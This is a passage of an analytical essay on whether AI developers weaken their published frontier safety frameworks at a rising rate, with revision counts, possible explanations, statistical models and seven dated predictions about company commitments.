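This test omits companies that never published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six such Seoul signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Those bound by the February 2025 deadline broke their commitment then, well before the cut-off. Including them would add broken commitments to the earlier period and so reduce any measured acceleration.

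Quiet edits, in which a company replaces a file without changing its version label, have a similar effect. Zhu found only two material differences from such edits, both in the file that Meta replaced in March 2025: the narrower scope and a different trigger for Meta's promise not to release a model. Neither is among the 113 early weakenings.

The frameworks got longer even as companies softened much of what was already in them. Companies added 173 commitments, 52 in the revisions completed before 2026 and 121 in the later ones. If additions count as changes, the share of changes that weakened something drops from 58% to 41%.

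But added commitments can't be assumed to offset dropped ones, because Zhu's codes don't measure how demanding a commitment is. A company that drops its promise to pause and adds three promises about paperwork has not become more careful. Nearly half of the later additions came from Meta's single revision, and some of Naver's may not be new, because the only complete public version of its 2024 framework is a summary page.

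A hazard rate should include added commitments in the risk set from the day they appear. The 121 recent additions will contribute many commitment-years in 2027, and the measured rate could fall because they are too new for companies to have revised them. Reporting separate rates for older and newer commitments would show whether the new ones are lowering the overall rate.

### A check from another team

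Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared two of the same pairs in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Human researchers scored each framework against 65 criteria and noted where a revision had lowered the score, so their scores are a useful check on a study coded largely by language models.

In its August 2025 revision, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in many places. For example, xAI said in the draft that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but said in the final version only that it might. Zhu coded 17 of the draft's 42 commitments as weakened and ten as strengthened.

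They found that Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision had less precise thresholds, vaguer plans for monitoring models after release, and a new provision that let the company consider how much risk its model added relative to competitors' models. The revision also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Zhu coded 17 of 33 commitments as weakened and seven as strengthened.

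The two studies agree on the direction of these revisions, but they aren't fully independent, because Zhu calibrated the coding partly with examples from the SaferAI comparison. The SaferAI team also reported only changes that weakened a framework, so their work can't confirm Zhu's count of strengthenings. Both revisions came before 2026, so the comparison supports the claim that companies weakened commitments but can't show whether the weakening later sped up.

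### Explanations for a rise

If the yearly rate did rise in 2026, there are several possible reasons, and they have different implications for what happens next.

#### New legal duties

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, review the frameworks at least once a year, and update them "as appropriate".

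The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) similarly requires signatories to reassess their frameworks every year and whenever they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. They must include a changelog in every update and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The underlying rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, but enforcement started a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

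These duties give companies a reason to revise their frameworks more often, and the frequency of revision is the part of the rate that rose. They can also encourage weaker wording, because a precise promise that once carried only reputational risk can now carry legal risk too. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

Two revisions show signs of this. Microsoft halved how often it would discuss improvements to its framework, and attributed the new schedule to "regulatory obligations" in a changelog that Zhu quotes. A legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. xAI replaced its limit on dishonesty with a general test that uses "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase that also appears in the EU code.

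The additions fit this explanation too. The EU code requires frameworks to include risk tiers, estimates of when models will exceed them, and a description of who is responsible for managing risks. Companies made 70% of their additions in revisions completed in 2026. A coder could check how many of the 121 additions match items on the EU or California lists.

On the other hand, the laws don't require companies to weaken anything, and companies can comply without weakening much. xAI's version of 30 December 2025, published two days before California's law took effect, weakened only one commitment. The timing is also ambiguous. With a cut-off of 2 August 2025, when the EU rules began to apply, the pooled share weakened falls from 50% before to 40% after.

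If the law is the main cause, the rate of revisions should rise once, while companies adapt their frameworks, and then level off as revisions become yearly.

#### Models nearing their thresholds

Companies may rewrite conditional promises just before a model triggers them. The clearest case is xAI, whose draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The full version of the framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

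Other evidence is consistent with this explanation but weaker. By its own account, Anthropic restructured its policy before its models reached the higher risk levels. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists changes made later in 2026 to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". A company might make such changes because a threshold has become inconvenient, or because it has learned that the old one was poorly defined.

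Naver's revision is hard to explain this way. Naver isn't among the leading developers, but it weakened 11 of its 17 commitments, a larger share than in all but two of the other revisions. Meta and Microsoft weakened less than a quarter of theirs.

To test this explanation, coders could record which risk each threshold concerns and how close the company's best model was to it at the time. If the explanation is right, we would expect companies to have weakened their commitments mostly in the areas where their models were closest to the thresholds. If they did, the rate of weakening could keep rising as more models reach more thresholds, which is the acceleration people warn about.

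#### Political change

The US administration that negotiated the White House commitments left office in January 2025. Companies may have expected the next administration to care less about whether they kept those commitments, and each company that backed away may have made it easier for others to do the same.

Zhu's data can't test this explanation, because only one traced revision came before the change of government. That revision, Anthropic's of October 2024, weakened 64% of its commitments, while the eleven later ones weakened 40% overall. The explanation predicts the opposite, but one revision is too few to serve as a baseline. Comparing American companies with foreign ones would help, since a change in Washington should affect foreign companies less. The South Korean company Naver is the only foreign one in Zhu's table, so the comparison would need other kinds of commitments.

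#### Correcting badly set promises

The companies wrote their first frameworks with almost no experience, so some changes may correct poorly chosen promises, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges.

Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If early promises were as likely to be too lax as too strict, corrections would strengthen and weaken them about equally often. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, with ten strengthenings and six weakenings, looks more like ordinary correction than most revisions do.

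First revisions weakened 42% of the commitments that Zhu traced, and later revisions weakened 44%. These rates don't support the possible defense that the first promises were mostly too strict because companies made them before they knew what keeping them would require. If that were so, first revisions should weaken the most, because later ones would have less left to correct.

Openness is another clue, because a company that has found a real mistake has little reason to be vague about fixing it. But companies precisely identified fewer than a third of the weakenings in their own accounts of the changes. Zhu warns against inferring intent from this, since changelog writers may prefer to describe the new measures they worked on. Coders could instead check whether the company gave a specific reason for each weakening and replaced the weakened commitment with something equally protective.

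## Writing predictions that later evidence can settle

One problem with the existing record is that nobody planned a test before the commitments ended. An analyst who writes predictions now can set the list of commitments, the rules for judging them and the predicted numbers before anyone knows the results.

### A forecast from July 2024

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Gallagher treats Anthropic's February 2026 revision as confirming the forecast.

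The forecast was fairly accurate about direction. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and a senior figure blamed competition. But it can't be used to test whether companies are abandoning promises faster, because it has no date, no rate and no rule for deciding whether it came true.

Without a date, the forecast can't be proved wrong, because a company that has kept its policy so far might still discard it next year. The word "inconvenient" is also too vague to test. OpenAI held up work on Astra in August 2026 rather than drop its security requirements, which looks like keeping an inconvenient promise, but a defender of the forecast could reply that the promise wasn't inconvenient enough. Without a rate, the forecast fits both a world where companies abandon 10% of their promises every year and one where that share keeps doubling.

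A testable version might have read: "By 31 December 2026, at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will have removed the central duty of a safety promise that was in their frameworks on 31 July 2024." This would test only whether companies abandon promises. To test whether they are doing so faster, Hermle and Leicht would also have needed to predict a higher rate of abandonment for 2026 than for 2025.

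### Setting up the test

1. Freeze a list of commitments in force on a stated day. Sixty is a manageable number, and drawing five at random from each of the twelve companies' frameworks keeps the analyst from picking promises that already look doomed.

2. Save a copy of every document and name the source that will settle each prediction. For a change in wording, this can be the company's framework page. For conduct, it might be a safety report or a statement from an outside evaluator. Name a second source in case the first disappears.

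3. Fix the ending rule, and name either the strict or the lenient version as the main analysis.

4. Set the review dates. A check after six months is useful for saving evidence, but the analyst shouldn't announce a result early because the count happens to look high.

5. Publish a probability for every prediction, along with the name of whoever will settle disputes. This person should not work for the companies or have made the predictions.

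### Turning each model into numbers

If the hazard is *h* per year, the expected number of endings among *N* commitments followed for a year is

N × (1 − e^(−h))

Under a constant-hazard model with the rate of 0.17 from the invented list of eight commitments, the formula gives 9.4 endings among 60 commitments. Multiplying 60 by 0.17 gives about 10, which is slightly too high because a commitment that ends in March can't end again in June. An accelerating model in which the hazard roughly doubles to 0.35 predicts 17.7 endings.

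Forecasters have to fix the rates in advance. The 95% interval around 0.17 ran from 0.04 to 0.51, so someone who predicted only a constant hazard could defend any result from 2 to 24 endings.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is under one model than under the other. If the endings are independent, the ratio for *k* endings among the 60 is

(0.295/0.156)^k × (0.705/0.844)^(60−k)

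Under the accelerating model, a commitment has a 0.295 chance of ending within the year and a 0.705 chance of surviving. Under the constant model, those chances are 0.156 and 0.844.

Endings from the same framework tend to come together, so the ratio overstates the evidence. A rough correction divides its logarithm by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, the same factor used earlier to find an effective number of endings. With *m* = 5 commitments from each framework, the factor is 3 when *r* is 0.5 and 5 when *r* is 1:

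| Endings | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 32 to 1 for constant | 3.2 to 1 for constant | 2.0 to 1 for constant |
| 14 | 1.9 to 1 for accelerating | 1.2 to 1 for accelerating | 1.1 to 1 for accelerating |
| 19 | 110 to 1 for accelerating | 4.8 to 1 for accelerating | 2.6 to 1 for accelerating |

Fourteen endings would give us almost no reason to favor either model, since both predict that number about equally well. Nineteen would look like decisive evidence for the accelerating model if the endings were independent. But if their correlation were 0.5, someone who started at even odds should be only about 83% confident in that model.

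Spreading the sample across companies helps a lot. If the 60 commitments came from three frameworks, 20 from each, the factor at a correlation of 0.5 would be 10.5, and 19 endings would favour acceleration by only 1.6 to 1.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better on both measures.

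Suppose three people forecast whether a company will publish a promised report on time:

| Forecast | Brier, if published | Brier, if late | Logarithmic, if published | Logarithmic, if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both scores reward forecasters for giving the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16 if they say 80%, and a worse score of 0.20 if they say 99%. The two scores differ mainly in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, while the logarithmic score is infinite if an event happens that the forecaster called impossible.

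If two models each forecast the number of endings, the difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. For 19 independent endings, the accelerating model would score better by 4.7, which is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio of 110.

### Seven predictions, dated 5 December 2026

For each prediction, "yes" is the result that would look worse for the companies' commitments. The first probability applies if the hazard is steady, and the second if it is rising. Most of the probabilities are rough judgements, though several are based partly on past rates. Someone who thinks a steady and a rising hazard are equally likely would publish the average of the two probabilities.

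| Prediction | If steady | If rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The next revisions weaken over 55% of commitments | 10% | 40% |
| 2. Companies publish at least 20 revisions in 2027 | 5% | 50% |
| 3. The 2026 cohort fails at least twice as fast as the 2024 cohort | 15% | 50% |
| 4. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends within a year | 16% | 30% |
| 5. Anthropic's delayed pretraining starts early or without explanation | 30% | 35% |
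| 6. Anthropic's next Risk Report lacks an outside review | 10% | 20% |
| 7. Anthropic misses its 15 December policy deadline | 15% | 15% |

#### 1. How much the next revisions weaken

This prediction covers the next labelled revision that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each publish by 31 December 2027. Anthropic often publishes small revisions, so coders should compare its version 3.4 with the text in force on that date. The prediction comes true if the average share of commitments weakened, removed or relocated is above 55%. The average excludes any company that publishes no revision.

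The published frameworks will settle this, and at least two people should code them using Zhu's codebook. The traced revisions of 2026 had an average share of 43%. Past revisions vary so much that, even with no trend, the average of six revisions would exceed 55% about one time in ten.

#### 2. How often companies revise

This is the number of new labelled versions of the twelve frameworks during 2027, according to the companies' own version histories. At the average rate across the whole record, there would be about 10 revisions that year. At the higher rate of early 2026 there would be about 15, and at twice that rate about 30.

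Anthropic alone could distort the count. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that successive versions came 392, 167, 44, 286, 37, 27, 27 and 43 days apart. The current version was 150 days old on 5 December. The count should be given both with and without Anthropic.

#### 3. New commitments compared with older ones

This prediction compares commitments that companies first made in 2026 with those they first made in 2024, each followed for exactly twelve months. It comes true if, under the strict rule, the rate of endings among the 2026 commitments is at least twice the rate among the 2024 commitments. The last of the 2026 commitments will reach twelve months on 31 December 2027.

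The companies' archived documents will settle the prediction, but someone must first trace Anthropic's two small revisions of spring 2025 and Google DeepMind's first revision. Each company should get equal weight so that Meta's many additions don't dominate the 2026 cohort.

#### 4. Anthropic's 14-day wait

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day delay before it uses a new model for research aimed at improving future models. The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable models without human involvement. Anthropic also plans risk assessments for internal training. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

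Anthropic has not yet written the wait into its policy, so the result of this prediction belongs outside the main count of commitments.

The prediction comes true if, by 30 November 2027, Anthropic has dropped or shortened its 14-day wait before using a new model, or admitted to using one sooner. The 14 days start when a finished model first becomes available inside the company, and safety testing doesn't count as use. A longer wait would strengthen the commitment, and a law requiring a wait of at least 14 days would end the observation without counting as a failure.

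Outsiders can't see when Anthropic's researchers start using a model, so the best sources are its safety reports and the independent evaluators who, according to Amodei, have begun working inside the company. For one promise over one year, a steady hazard of 0.17 gives a 16% chance that the promise is dropped, and the accelerated hazard of 0.35 gives a 30% chance. If Anthropic drops the wait within the year, that favours acceleration by 1.9 to 1, while keeping it favours a steady hazard by only 1.2 to 1.

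#### 5. The delayed pretraining

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company may wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress".

Anthropic alone decides whether it is satisfied with the progress, so outsiders couldn't show that it started pretraining without meeting this condition. The prediction instead relies on events that can be checked. It comes true if pretraining starts before 1 January 2027, or if pretraining starts by 31 March and Anthropic hasn't explained by 30 June what progress satisfied it. If Anthropic hasn't disclosed a start date by 30 June, the result is "unresolved".

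A good explanation would name a standard the company met. Gangwar reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 employees to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Those figures measure effort, not how many serious weaknesses remain.

#### 6. Outside review of Anthropic's next Risk Report

This tests a conditional promise whose condition Anthropic says it has met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models". Its report on its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

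At this threshold, Anthropic plans to publish Risk Reports on its safeguards and have at least one "disinterested external party" review them. The prediction comes true if Anthropic's next Risk Report appears by 30 June 2027 and no such review has appeared by 30 September. Coders will use the report and the reviewer's own statement to settle it. If no report appears by 30 June, the prediction stays unresolved, and coders should check separately whether Anthropic missed a deadline.

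#### 7. A deadline ten days away

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators with deeper access to AI companies. A prediction that Anthropic will miss this target comes true if the proposal isn't public by the end of that day.

The policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments", so a late proposal wouldn't break a promise. A late proposal would also provide almost no evidence about acceleration, which is why the two probabilities are equal. The prediction is useful as practice, because a team can learn within two weeks whether its sources and rules work.

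### Results that would count against acceleration

The first three predictions matter most because they compare rates. If all three fail, the evidence favours a steady hazard by about 5 to 1, assuming they are independent. The real ratio is lower because the same revision can affect all three.

A yes-or-no answer also loses information, so the underlying numbers should be published too. The clearest evidence against acceleration would be 10 or fewer revisions in 2027, an average share weakened of 40% or less, and a 2026 cohort that lasts at least as long as the 2024 one. About 15 revisions of the usual severity would suggest that the rate rose once in 2026 and then levelled off above its 2024 level, as the explanation based on new laws predicts.

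Dramatic events at one company should count for less. If Anthropic dropped its 14-day wait in March 2027, the news would probably cover it extensively, but some failures like that would happen every year even if the hazard were steady.

### How these forecasts go wrong

#### Vague wording

If a promise is vague, a prediction about whether it will be kept will be vague too. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose evaluations still applied. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the release,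 it published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

A forecast that "Google will evaluate major updates" would have been easier to settle if it had named the benchmark, the size of the increase that made an update major, and the date by which an evaluation had to be public. Without those details, people would have argued about whether it came true.

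Some goals are worded so that a company can hardly fail to meet them. Anthropic aims to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to by 15 January 2027. It also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July, but people could disagree about how many that requires. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of a goal to prototype extremely secure working environments, while noting that it had not focused on matching physical security. A forecaster needs someone other than the company to make that assessment, even if Anthropic's is fair.

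#### Sources that disappear

Zhu had to get fourteen of the files in the collection from the Internet Archive and could not find three other known versions. Zhu stored each file with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Forecasters should do the same on the day they freeze the list.

Company archives can help settle predictions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals with their original wording, target date and status. It shows that Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for testing its safeguards, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, before the target date of 1 January.

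Forecasters still need their own copies of a commitment, because a small edit can change what counts as keeping it. Anthropic had planned to update Claude's public constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July 2026 it changed the plan so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, and called this a clarification. Deployment may come long after the internal update, so the new deadline can be much later.

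#### Companies that know they are being watched

If the team published its list of 60 promises, a company might keep those and neglect the rest. The survival of those 60 would then no longer show how long other promises last. To avoid this, the team can keep the list secret, publish only a hash of it, and reveal the list at the final review. Anyone can then check the list against the hash, so the team can't quietly swap commitments. The seven predictions above are public, so companies could still react to them.

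Companies sometimes publish goals because they want the public to react. Anthropic says it published its roadmap as a "forcing function" to help its departments coordinate, so it wants public attention to make missing its goals more damaging. Its record on those goals therefore can't show how it treats promises that nobody tracks.

Companies can also respond by promising less. If forecasters penalise every missed date, a company may stop giving dates, and the measured failure rate will fall because there are fewer deadlines to miss. To detect this, the team should report how many new commitments companies make each year, and how many of them include a deadline or a measurable threshold.
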